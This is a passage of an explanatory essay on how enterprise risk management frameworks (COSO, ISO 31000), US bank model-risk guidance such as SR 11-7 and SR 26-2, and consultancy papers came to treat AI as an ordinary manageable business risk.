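# How enterprise risk management came to frame AI as an ordinary manageable risk

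## How enterprise risk management works and how it spread

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company-wide process for identifying, scoring, treating and reporting everything that could affect the company's objectives. The most widely used ERM framework comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a US body of five accounting and finance associations. ERM's working document is the risk register, which lists the company's risks with a score, an owner and a set of controls for each.

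AI now appears on such lists. In the latest figures from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2026) on the top five risks that organisations face, 48% named digital disruption, including AI, compared with 24% for the supply chain and 23% for fraud. Respondents to Risk.net's annual poll, *Top 10 op risks 2026* (2026), ranked AI fifth on a list that also includes outsourcing and fraud. *Risk Factors* (2026) reports that AI rose from tenth to second in the insurer Allianz's 2026 ranking, just above business interruption and supply chain disruption.

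These polls asked about categories of risk, so the answers naturally came back as categories, and companies rarely publish the risk registers themselves. Still, the answers fit the way enterprise risk management works. The method explains much of how a general-purpose technology, some of whose abilities surprise its own makers, came to occupy one row of a register beside fraud and late deliveries. It had its present shape well before most companies had any AI to worry about.

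### The cycle

The process starts from objectives. The other widely used text is ISO 31000, published by the International Organization for Standardization. Its current edition, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) defines risk similarly, but uses the word only for events that would hurt the objectives and calls those that would help "opportunities".

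Both definitions tie risk to the aims of one organisation, so the same event can be a grave risk to one company and no risk to another. Harm to outsiders counts to the extent that it affects the organisation's aims, which may include obeying the law or keeping its customers. ISO asks organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders when they choose how to respond to a risk, but each organisation decides how much weight to give those views.

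Once objectives are set, the board and management decide the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it will accept to achieve them. In their research review *Enterprise Risk Management*, Bromiley, McShane and colleagues (2015) call such terms vague and ask whether firms have a consistent appetite.

Managers then identify risks, often through interviews and workshops. In 2004 COSO published a table of event categories to remind them what to consider. It lists "fraudulent activity" under personnel, suppliers under process, and both electronic commerce and "emerging technology" under external technological factors. From the start, then, the table had a category that could include AI.

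Managers then score each risk on how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. A risk that is low on both generally needs no more thought, while one that is high on both needs a great deal. COSO concedes that everything in between calls for difficult judgement. The likelihood depends on the time horizon. In COSO's example, a company in California is almost certain to face an earthquake above magnitude 6.0 if no horizon is set, but is much less likely to face one within two years. COSO advises managers to use the horizon of their own strategy, which for many companies is the short to middle term, but not to ignore risks further out.

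Companies base their risk estimates on past events where possible, preferably their own. A manager estimating production stoppages first looks at how often the machines have failed, then at figures for the industry. COSO warns that the past can mislead when conditions change, and that managers are overconfident in their estimates. Where data are missing, managers rely on judgement and on scales such as high, medium and low. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, and that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe. In such cases, it advises combining several techniques.

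Managers score each risk twice. Inherent risk is the risk before the organisation does anything about it, and residual risk is what remains after the controls. A made-up register for a manufacturer, with scales from one to five and likelihood multiplied by impact, might contain these rows:

| Risk | Owner | Inherent score | Controls | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Finance director | 4 × 4 = 16 | Two approvals for every payment | 2 × 4 = 8 |
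| Late delivery by a key supplier | Head of purchasing | 4 × 3 = 12 | A second supplier | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Errors or misuse of AI tools | Chief information officer | 4 × 4 = 16 | List of approved tools; staff check the output | 2 × 4 = 8 |

If the board tolerates any score up to 9, all three rows fall within its risk appetite and nobody has to do more. Scoring is attractive because it makes unlike risks comparable and lets a board read the page in a minute. But fraud and AI both score 8, even though the fraud score may rest on ten years of loss records and the AI score on an afternoon's workshop. Multiplication also gives a rare disaster and a constant nuisance the same score of 5. ISO leaves each organisation to decide how to determine the level of a risk and does not prescribe this arithmetic.

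Treatment is the step at which somebody acts. COSO distinguishes four responses and has a small case for each:

- **Avoidance:** a non-profit decided against providing medical services to its members and set up a referral service.
- **Reduction:** a stock-clearing corporation that could not accept outages of more than three hours bought better back-up systems.
- **Sharing:** a university handed its dormitories to a property management company.
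- **Acceptance:** a government agency worked out that insuring its buildings against fire would cost more than the likely cost of replacing them, and kept the risk.

ISO's list is longer and includes taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity. ISO also cautions that a treatment can fail or create new risks. If no treatment works, the organisation should record the risk and keep it under review. The process can therefore continue with a danger on the register that nobody knows how to reduce.

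The last steps are monitoring and reporting. In the ordinary course of business, line managers watch for figures that look wrong, and from time to time auditors or the managers evaluate the whole system. Reports get shorter as they move up the organization. In COSO's framework, the board hears about the most significant risks and whether management is responding to them properly, and it may ask to hear only about deficiencies above a certain level of seriousness. Then the cycle starts again, although both COSO and ISO say the steps overlap in practice.

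Under ERM, managers are supposed to look at the company's risks as a portfolio, whereas the older habit was to manage each risk by itself. Bromiley and colleagues give the example of a corporation in which one division loses when the euro rises and another loses when it falls, so the corporation as a whole may be little affected. Risks that are minor alone can also compound. In an example from COSO, a valve leaks propane in a warehouse, staff keep the doors shut to hold in the heat, and the door motor sparks when an approaching driver opens the doors by remote control. Managers combine risks across all the units of their own company, but not beyond it.

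COSO makes fairly modest claims for the process. It offers "reasonable assurance" that a company will meet its objectives for reliable reporting and compliance with the law, which the company largely controls. For strategic and operational objectives, which also depend on outside events, it offers assurance only that management and the board will learn in good time how far the company has progressed toward them. COSO also warns that staff can collude to get around controls and that managers can override those controls.

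### The three lines

Most large organisations divide the work of filling in and challenging a risk register according to the three lines model, which the IIA (2020) published as a revision of the older "three lines of defence". The first line consists of the people who make and sell the product or run the service, and they own the risks that come with it. The second line, which usually includes compliance officers, security teams and the ERM function, supplies expertise on risk and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and answers to the board.

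The lines are designed to differ in independence. Second-line staff remain part of management and, according to the IIA, "are never fully independent" of it, even where they have a direct channel to the board. Internal auditors are independent because the board hires and fires their chief and approves their plan, and because they may not give assurance on work for which they are or recently were responsible. If a company puts its chief auditor in charge of ERM, as some do, someone from outside has to audit it.

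Under the three lines model, the department that uses an AI tool owns the risk, a risk or compliance team questions it, and the auditors check that both did what the policy requires. Assigning these roles does not ensure that any of the three understands the tool.

### From accounting fraud to all risk

Companies used to manage different risks in different departments. Bromiley and colleagues write that the finance department handled currencies and interest rates, insurance staff natural catastrophes and liability, and operations quality and safety, each with its own tools. Some practitioners had called for managing these risks together since the 1970s, and the phrase "enterprise risk management" seems to date from 1996. But the version that became dominant came from people with a narrower concern.

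In 1985 five US associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives set up a commission on fraudulent financial reporting. Its chairman was James Treadway, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The commission's 1987 report complained, among other things, that auditors, executives and academics had different concepts of internal control, meaning the checks that make an organisation's operations, reporting and legal compliance reliable, and that they had no common benchmark. The associations continued working together as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO) to produce one. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand wrote it, taking three years instead of the planned one, and COSO published it in 1992 as *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*. Several people who did the work after the commission's report recount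 this history in the SEC Historical Society's *COSO at 30 Years* (2015).

The COSO framework at first drew less attention than hoped. Larry Rittenberg, a former COSO chairman, recalled that auditors used to debits and credits found it unstructured, but that the major auditing textbooks adopted it, so the next generation of auditors learned it as students. Then Enron and WorldCom collapsed, and in July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 requires the managers of public companies to report on their controls over financial reporting and the auditors to attest to them. Both needed a standard for judging those controls. The Act did not name COSO's, but according to David Landsittel, another former chairman, about 99% of the companies concerned use it. Richard Steinberg, who led the drafting of the framework, suggested that without it Congress might never have included section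 404, since the SEC had twice proposed such reporting and dropped it, partly because no accepted standard of "effective" control existed. Steinberg is not a neutral witness, but the framework did precede the legal requirement by ten years, which supports his account.

*The organizational dynamics of Enterprise Risk Management* (Arena, Arnaboldi and Azzone, 2010) traces a similar development in Britain, where the failures of Barings Bank, Maxwell and others led to corporate governance codes that tied internal control to risk management and reached beyond finance. This made risk management the work of accountants and auditors as much as of insurers and engineers.

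COSO had begun work on a broader framework in 2001 and hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the successor of Coopers & Lybrand, to write it. The ERM framework, published in 2004, includes all of the internal control framework and adds strategy, risk appetite and the portfolio view. According to Rittenberg, it was new because it started with objectives rather than with risks, as the existing literature did. COSO invited regulators to refer to the framework when setting expectations for companies, and hoped that universities would teach its terms.

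ISO followed with the first edition of ISO 31000 in 2009 and the second in 2018, and a third is in draft. Between the first two editions, PwC rewrote the COSO framework again. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) replaces the eight components of 2004 with five, which contain twenty principles: governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting; performance; review and revision; and information, communication and reporting. The cycle is almost unchanged and appears under "performance" as principles 10 to 14: identify risks, assess their severity, prioritise them, respond, and take a portfolio view. COSO also corrected what it considered misconceptions, including the idea that ERM means taking an inventory of risks, by stating that ERM is "more than a risk listing". The correction suggests that many companies had treated it as one. The executive summary mentions AI only once, as a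 tool that could help risk managers find patterns in data.

### Why COSO's version won

By the time COSO's 2004 framework was established, there were some 80 models of risk management, and COSO's was not very different from the rest. In *Hybridized Professional Groups and Institutional Work*, Hayne and Free (2014) sought to explain why it became the standard within about five years. They interviewed executives and consultants inside and outside COSO and compared their accounts with theories of how management ideas spread.

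In those theories, gurus usually propose an idea, professional bodies standardise it and business publishers popularise it. COSO did all three jobs itself. It could do so because it was what the two researchers call a "hybridized professional group". An advisory council of consultants, professors and company executives guided the drafting, and each knew a different part of the audience. Smith School of Business, at Hayne's university, recounts in its article on the study, *The Midwife of Risk Management*, that COSO's people then wrote how-to guides and gave talks, while PwC built matching tools and promoted the framework to its clients.

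The other advantage was the wording. COSO describes its definition of ERM as "purposefully broad", fit for any organisation, industry or sector. Hayne argues that this ambiguity helped because a company could adopt some of the prescriptions, adapt them to its business and say that it used the framework, without getting lost in carrying out the whole. The accounting scholar Michael Power had made a related point about internal control in a 2007 book. Magne (2011), in *Organized Uncertainty*, summarises Power's point as being that the vagueness of such concepts is an asset, because people with different interests can all use them.

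The explanation is persuasive, though interviews about one success cannot show which advantage mattered most. Sarbanes-Oxley may have mattered more than the drafting. Because the law required a framework of this kind, nearly every listed company in the United States already used COSO's internal control framework, and it was easy to move to a second COSO framework that contained the first. Proof that ERM worked played little part. Bromiley and colleagues found that studies of its effect were too mixed in their results and too weak in method to support any general conclusion. They also mention that the Institute of Internal Auditors had praised the mortgage lender Countrywide as a model of ERM a year before the 2008 crisis brought it down.

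The loose wording also meant that a company could say it used ERM without revealing much about what it did. Arena and colleagues followed three companies from 2002 to 2008 and found that ERM developed differently in each, depending on existing practices and on who took charge of it. Some managers saw it as a formality. Jabbour, Cullen and Crawford (2025), in *Enterprise risk management*, found that its development at a large UK insurer depended on risk managers and other professions working on it together. Power had warned as early as 2004 that risk management was turning into the management of everything.

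Enterprise risk management loosely defines risk as whatever may affect a company's objectives, which made it easy to extend to AI. Under that definition, AI is a risk once the company or a competitor uses it. The company can add AI to its risk register under the existing procedure by assigning it a likelihood, an impact and an owner. Accountants and consultants, including COSO, could apply the existing framework when they later wrote guidance on AI.

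## How bank rules for models came to cover AI

Banks already had a more technical method than the risk register, called model risk management. They use it to inventory, validate and monitor quantitative models whose errors or misuse could cause losses. It requires someone to examine the model and test it against evidence, whereas a manager can score AI on a risk register after a short discussion.

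US supervisors developed model risk management for tools such as credit scores. They later applied it, without writing new guidance, to machine learning, in which a computer derives its own rules from data. In April 2026 they declined to extend it to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, and to agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems.

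### What supervisors meant by a model

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997. In 2000 it issued a broader bulletin on validating the computer models that banks used to measure risk and value assets, and called for review by people who had not built them. Supervisors cared because banks act on their models' results. If a model underestimates the chance of default, the bank lends too much at too low an interest rate, and the losses may take years to show.

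The 2008 financial crisis showed this on a larger scale. Banks relied on models that underestimated correlations under extreme stress, and nobody independent challenged the models enough, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

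SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but banks spent heavily on complying with it, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under one federal statute.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers any method that does this, whatever technique it uses. A formula with six terms and a neural network with a million parameters are both models if they produce a probability of default, so supervisors could later apply the guidance to machine learning without rewriting it.

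Bank supervisors attribute model risk to two sources. The model may be wrong, or people may use a sound model for an unsuitable purpose, such as assessing self-employed borrowers with a scorecard built on data from salaried ones.

### How a bank checks a model

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 but kept its main steps. A credit scorecard, the kind of model the OCC was writing about in 1997, shows how these steps work. It awards points for facts on a loan application, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The total corresponds to a probability that the borrower will default within, say, a year.

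The bank first enters the scorecard in its model inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. It then judges the model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and on exposure, meaning how heavily business decisions rely on its output. Exposure can be measured by a number, such as the size of the loan portfolio. The agencies regard models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as generally riskier than others. A scorecard used to decide on billions of dollars of mortgages therefore gets a thorough examination, while one that ranks names for a mailing list may get little more than an inventory entry and an occasional check.

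The agencies also use "inherent risk" to mean the risk that comes from how a model is built, including its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. The term has a different meaning on a risk register.

Validation checks whether the model is soundly designed and performs as intended. It normally takes place before first use. If the business cannot wait, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until the validators have finished. Validation has three components.

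The validators examine a model's conceptual soundness by reviewing its design, assumptions and choice of data. With a scorecard, they can read the points one by one and check that missed payments lower the score. They can also look for gaps in the data. For example, a bank has no repayment record for applicants it turned down, so a scorecard built only on past customers may misjudge people unlike them.

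Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose that a bank scored 7,000 borrowers a year ago (the figures are made up):

| Predicted chance of default | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 43 |
| 3% | 2,000 | 60 | 66 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 131 |

Chance easily explains the gaps in the first two rows. In the third, if borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6, so the excess of 51 defaults is nearly six standard deviations. Either the scorecard misjudges risky borrowers or something such as a recession has hit many of them at once. Whatever the cause, the validators have evidence that the lending department cannot easily dismiss, and the bank may have to recalibrate the scorecard or build a new one.

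Ongoing monitoring means repeating these comparisons as customers, products and markets change. A scorecard that nobody has changed can become less accurate because loan applicants no longer resemble the people in the original data.

The findings help only if someone acts on them, so the agencies ask for effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. In keeping with the three lines model, internal audit checks whether the process is rigorous and whether people follow it, but does not repeat the reviewers' work.

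Many banks buy models instead of building them, and the seller may keep the code, data or method secret. The agencies still expect the bank to learn how a bought model works, validate it and monitor its results. They also want banks to assess model risk in aggregate, since models that share data, assumptions or methods can go wrong together. Like the portfolio view in enterprise risk management, this assessment covers only one organization's risks, in this case those from the models the bank itself uses.

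The agencies concede that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

### Machine learning under the old rules

Machine learning made conceptual soundness harder to judge, because a machine-learned credit model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can read off as points. Outcomes analysis works as before, since the model's predictions can still be compared with whether borrowers default or repay, but banks have to rely on it more. In SR 26-2 the agencies accept that for some models, measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of the theory.

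The OCC made the coverage of AI explicit in August 2021, in the model risk management booklet of its handbook for examiners. If a bank decided that an AI system was not a model, the OCC still expected risk management in proportion to the function the system supported.

Earlier that year, the federal agencies had asked the public about banks' use of AI, including whether the existing rules needed clarifying (ABA Banking Journal, 2021). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that "AI is a technology like any other" and that the risks described in the request could be managed. The agencies did not then write separate model-risk rules for AI.

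Banks' trade groups used the old guidance to argue against new law, though they also wanted it loosened. In a letter to the White House, the American Bankers Association (ABA) listed model risk guidance among the existing rules that it said cover nearly all the risks of AI, but also asked for the guidance to be updated, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Bank Policy Institute also wrote to the White House, complaining that outdated frameworks were delaying AI tools for detecting fraud and defending against cyberattacks, as *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports.

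British and Canadian regulators also covered AI under their model risk rules, but defined models more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Under its definition, a model's output can be qualitative, so a system that produces text can count as a model.

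Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Neither supervisor made an exception for generative AI. By July 2026, the consulting firm CRA was describing the international approaches as increasingly divergent (*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026).

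### A language model in place of the scorecard

Suppose a bank buys access to a general-purpose language model and uses it to sort customers' complaints by subject, draft replies to them, and answer any questions staff have about the bank's policies.

The American definition already fits language models poorly, because it requires a model to produce quantitative estimates. A language model does calculate the probability of each possible next piece of text, but bank staff use only the resulting text, such as a letter to a customer, which is not a quantitative estimate.

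The inventory still works if the bank lists each use separately instead of giving the product a single entry. Keeping it complete is difficult because anyone with a browser can start using a chatbot, whereas a scorecard reaches the lending department through a formal project. According to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), another opinion article, published in American Banker, every bank has somebody using a personal AI tool on a work laptop without the compliance department's knowledge.

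Materiality also still applies, though there is no loan portfolio to measure. The bank can instead ask what happens if the output is wrong. A misfiled complaint wastes a few minutes, while a letter that wrongly denies a refund may break the law.

Conceptual soundness is the first part of the procedure for which the bank has too little to examine. The bank can review the instructions it gives the model and the documents the model draws on, but not the training data if the developer keeps them secret. Even with full access, its validators would find billions of numerical weights and nothing resembling the rule that missed payments lower the score. The developer also did not design the model for complaints handling, so it contains no theory of complaints handling to assess. That leaves comparison with other models, which the agencies allow.

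Outcomes analysis works differently for each job. For sorting, the bank can use ordinary validation, much like the scorecard's, by taking 1,000 complaints that experienced staff have already sorted and counting how often the model's sorting matches theirs.

No later event shows whether a draft letter was good. Reviewers can grade a sample for false statements and omissions, but another panel might grade the same drafts differently. Even so, if reviewers find no serious error in 500 drafts, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%. At 100,000 letters a month, that would still allow up to about 600 serious errors a month.

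The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. That is reasonable for letters about known types of complaint, but not for an assistant that staff may ask anything, because nobody can draw a fair sample of questions that people have yet to think of. *AI Model Risk Management Checklist* (2026), a practitioners' guide, says that "you can't backtest a chatbot". This is about right for an open-ended chatbot but too strong for one with a single narrow task.

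Monitoring a language model is different because the developer may replace the model itself, whereas the scorecard stays the same while conditions around it change. The result of the 500-letter test applies only to the version the bank tested. The bank can repeat the test on every new version if the developer gives notice, or pay to keep an old version for a while. But the repeated test checks only for failures the bank already knows about, and a new version may have abilities that the old one lacked.

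Through effective challenge, the bank's experts can get the instructions rewritten, the access narrowed or the product dropped, but rarely the model itself changed, because it belongs to another company with many other customers.

The American Banker article on regulatory silence concludes that validating these tools before deployment is "nearly impossible". That is true of the open-ended assistant, but a bank could validate the complaint sorter in a week or two. Validation works less well as the use becomes more general, and developers are selling these tools for general use.

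If the bank lets the system act as an agent and pay refunds, instead of only drafting letters about them, it has to check the system's accuracy and also decide what the system may do, up to what amount, and who can stop it. SR 11-7's validation procedure offers little help with those decisions because it was written for models whose output a person or another program then used.

### SR 26-2 and its footnote

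On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new text is shorter and looser throughout. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold, according to Orrick, was $1 billion. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many models or complex ones.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they note in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

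The definition of a model is narrower too. A model must now be "complex", and the agencies have dropped the word "mathematical" from the list of theories it may apply. They exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. Orrick notes that the agencies have also cut much of the detail on validation, including the passages on checking code and on separating validators from developers in reporting lines and pay. The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure.

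In a footnote to the definition, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers other AI, so everything described above applies to a machine-learned credit model.

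The footnote in effect moves generative AI from model risk specialists to general risk managers. A bank's "risk management and governance practices" are its enterprise risk management, with the risk register, the risk appetite statement and the three lines. The result is a little odd, because a credit model that the bank can test against thousands of known outcomes falls under a more demanding discipline than an agent that talks to customers and moves money.

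According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the ABA thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" and said examiners had often judged banks' use of AI under the old guidance.

### What has filled the gap

When the OCC announced SR 26-2, it wrote that the agencies planned "in the near future" to ask the public for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, includes none on that subject, so the agencies apparently still had not issued the request nearly eight months after the announcement.

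By June, examiners had already begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group of state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Most of those banks are presumably far below the $30 billion mark.

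The federal agencies excluded agentic AI, but state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). By October, six people familiar with the matter were saying that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

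The fullest official answer came on 4 November, when the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the framework calls AI "super intelligence" (SI). Examiners nevertheless "should not treat SI as a separate and distinct risk category", and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. The OCC reasons that AI creates or changes risks in categories that banks already have, such as credit, compliance and operations, and that banks should handle them there, which is also the logic of the risk register.

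The framework differs from the older guidance in how it judges risk. Classification may depend more on the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, though the agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2.

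The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the suggested controls. A bank may write down what a system is and isn't for, which data it can access, which actions it can take and when a person must step in. Depending on the use, a person either approves each action beforehand or watches and can intervene. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. These controls are optional, since the framework creates no requirements or expectations for banks.

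Banks publish little about their own practices, so these are harder to establish. The two American Banker opinion articles say that banks commonly sign a contract with a model provider, set up a governance committee, and approve a list of tools while banning the rest. Both articles argue that this is insufficient, because a contract may protect the bank's data but does not control how staff use the output, and a bank cannot rely on a ban without evidence that people obey it. American Banker also cites a Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had mature governance for them. Those figures cover companies in general, and banks may well do better because they have longer experience of supervision.

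Since most banks buy their language models, rules on suppliers matter too. In September the agencies invited comment on new guidance for managing third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The OCC later announced a longer comment period.

### Misfit or pause

One can read the exclusion as an admission that the method does not fit. The comparison with the scorecard supports this reading, as does the definition in SR 26-2, which still requires a quantitative estimate. The American Banker article on regulatory silence calls the new guidance's flexibility "an honest acknowledgment" that nobody can fully validate a tool whose behaviour changes after deployment and whose uses depend on what its users think of. The other article also says that SR 11-7 did not suit language models, but criticizes the agencies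 for removing a framework without replacing it.

One can also read it as a pause. The agencies called generative AI new and fast-changing, which will be less true in a few years, and they announced a request for information, the usual step before further guidance. They did not write that generative AI produces no estimates or that validation cannot work on it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use, which suggests that the existing approach can be extended. Britain and Canada had already extended it, and the OCC's November framework has a section headed "Model Risk Management Extensions".

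The agencies' wording favours the pause. They were also loosening the rules for all models at the time, which Orrick describes as part of a broader effort to make supervision less prescriptive. The footnote may partly reflect that effort, as well as any view the agencies held about language models.

But the content of the November framework is closer to the first reading. Morrison Foerster reports that under the framework "certain" principles of model risk management may be instructive, and banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. The inventory, the named owner and the monitoring are easy to apply to AI. Testing predictions against outcomes, which made the banks' model risk management rigorous, works only for narrow tasks. For other tasks, the OCC relies on limits to what the system may do and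 on people who can stop it.

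## How accountants and consultants turned AI into a business risk

When US bank supervisors left generative AI to banks' general risk management in 2026, risk managers already had plenty of guidance on AI. Internal auditors, accounting firms and consultancies had been writing it since at least 2017. They started from their existing methods and treated AI as one more risk to a company's objectives. Some also listed dangers to the public, but the controls they recommended were mostly meant to protect the company.

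### The first papers

An early example is the IIA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which said that internal auditing "should approach AI as it approaches everything", by systematically evaluating risk management, control and governance. It assured members that they did not have to be data scientists, and warned that the profession "cannot be left behind".

The IIA gave seven examples of AI risks. Four concern biases, logic errors, poor testing, and products that cause harm and so lead to "financial and/or reputational damage". The other three are that customers might reject the company's AI, competitors might get ahead, and the investment might earn too little.

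The institute did look further ahead, using a classification of AI by the computer scientist Arend Hintze whose fourth type is a self-aware machine. In the IIA's illustration, a self-aware car would stop for a pedestrian because it would want a car to stop if it were in the pedestrian's place. The institute comments "Wow," and expects research to lead to practical applications of such machines. Its framework covers them under "the black box factor", the component for systems whose workings are hard to see.

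The consultancies wrote for executives who were deciding how much to invest. PwC (2018) surveyed 1,000 US executives and reported that they worried about AI risks "that could undermine investments".

Cheatham, Javanmardian and Samandari (2019), three partners at the consultancy McKinsey, took a wider view in *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*. They listed possible harms to individuals, organisations and society, including harms to national security and political stability, but set aside job losses as beyond their scope. They warned that people could die, and that controlling the key risks would take far more effort than most organisations were used to. Yet they called risk identification "a well-developed art" that companies could apply directly to AI. Their sample controls included fairness reviews, model testing and limits on access. In their main case, managers at a European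 bank ranked poor or biased product recommendations among their top risks and arranged for staff to check some recommendations before customers saw them. That control was sensible for the bank, but the article offers nothing comparable for political stability.

Two years later another McKinsey team, two of whose four members were company lawyers, published *Getting to know—and manage—your biggest AI risks* (Buehler, Dooley and colleagues, 2021). It sorted AI risks into a grid of six risk types, such as privacy and fairness, and six business contexts, such as data and contracts. The team wrote that avoiding AI was not "a viable option". To rank the risks, they borrowed the Hand formula from US negligence law, under which a company is liable if preventing a harm would have cost less than the probability of the harm times the loss.

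In their example, a maker of self-driving trucks could spend $10 million on a model that recognises migrating herds. Without it, the trucks would have about 20 collisions a year, each costing $100,000, or $4 million if someone dies. If a quarter of them are fatal, the yearly cost is 15 × $0.1 million + 5 × $4 million = $21.5 million, so the company should build the model. If only a tenth are fatal, the cost is 18 × $0.1 million + 2 × $4 million = $9.8 million, and on one year's figures the formula no longer requires the model, although two collisions a year would still kill people. If the company counts two years of collisions, the formula requires the model again. The formula is easy to apply, but someone must first supply the fatality rate, the price of a death and the time horizon.

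### COSO's paper of 2021

COSO had more authority than any one consultancy because nearly every listed US company already used its internal control framework. In September 2021 it published *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021), which it had commissioned from two partners and a principal at Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms. The paper applied the components of COSO's 2017 ERM framework to AI.

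They list five risks, while noting that there are others:

- bias and unreliable results caused by unsuitable data
- outputs that nobody can understand or explain
- inappropriate use of data
- attacks that extract data or manipulate the model
- "societal stresses" from the rapid spread of AI

The consequences they name are damage to the company's reputation, lost shareholder value, regulatory fines and lawsuits. All of these fall on the company, even though the last risk on the list concerns society. Elsewhere they do acknowledge harm to other people, such as patients misdiagnosed by a model that nobody monitors. Their chart of "example players" also lists the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, under regulatory compliance.

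In a Deloitte survey that the authors cite, 56% of companies using AI said they were slowing its adoption because of the risks. The authors doubt that companies can do this for long and stay competitive. They suggest it may be more prudent to manage the risks better "rather than tapping the brakes". Their possible responses to a risk include not using a model, but also "pursue", which means accepting more risk for better performance, for example by using the model more widely.

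The authors make their main claim on page 7: "Fortunately, AI is like other technological components of an organization", so effective ERM can govern it successfully. Earlier in the same paragraph, they write of the "unique risks" of AI. They seem to mean that existing methods can manage these new risks, which would make the two statements compatible. They support the comparison only briefly, arguing that people write AI as software, so it needs governance and controls just as financial reporting and software development do.

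That was a reasonable description of much corporate AI in 2021. The paper's examples include models that set insurance terms or predict when a conveyor belt will fail. In its account, a company building a model first defines a business problem, then chooses the data, tests and measure of success to fit it. The description fits a general-purpose language model less well, because such a model does not start from any one company's business problem. The paper does not discuss this limit. Paul Sobel, then COSO's chairman, put the same idea more simply in Journal of Accountancy's *How to use COSO to implement and scale AI projects* (2021), urging companies to look at AI "just like any other type of risk or initiative".

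The authors also remark that no authoritative framework for AI ethics exists, and present Deloitte's own trademarked Trustworthy AI framework as a "valuable lens to complement" COSO's. The framework covers whether AI is fair, transparent, accountable, reliable, private and secure. In the chapter on performance, they call these qualities the "pillars" of trustworthy AI and use them to organise some of the advice. They state in the summary that Deloitte's framework is not authoritative, but a reader who follows the paper will use both frameworks.

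### From principles to controls

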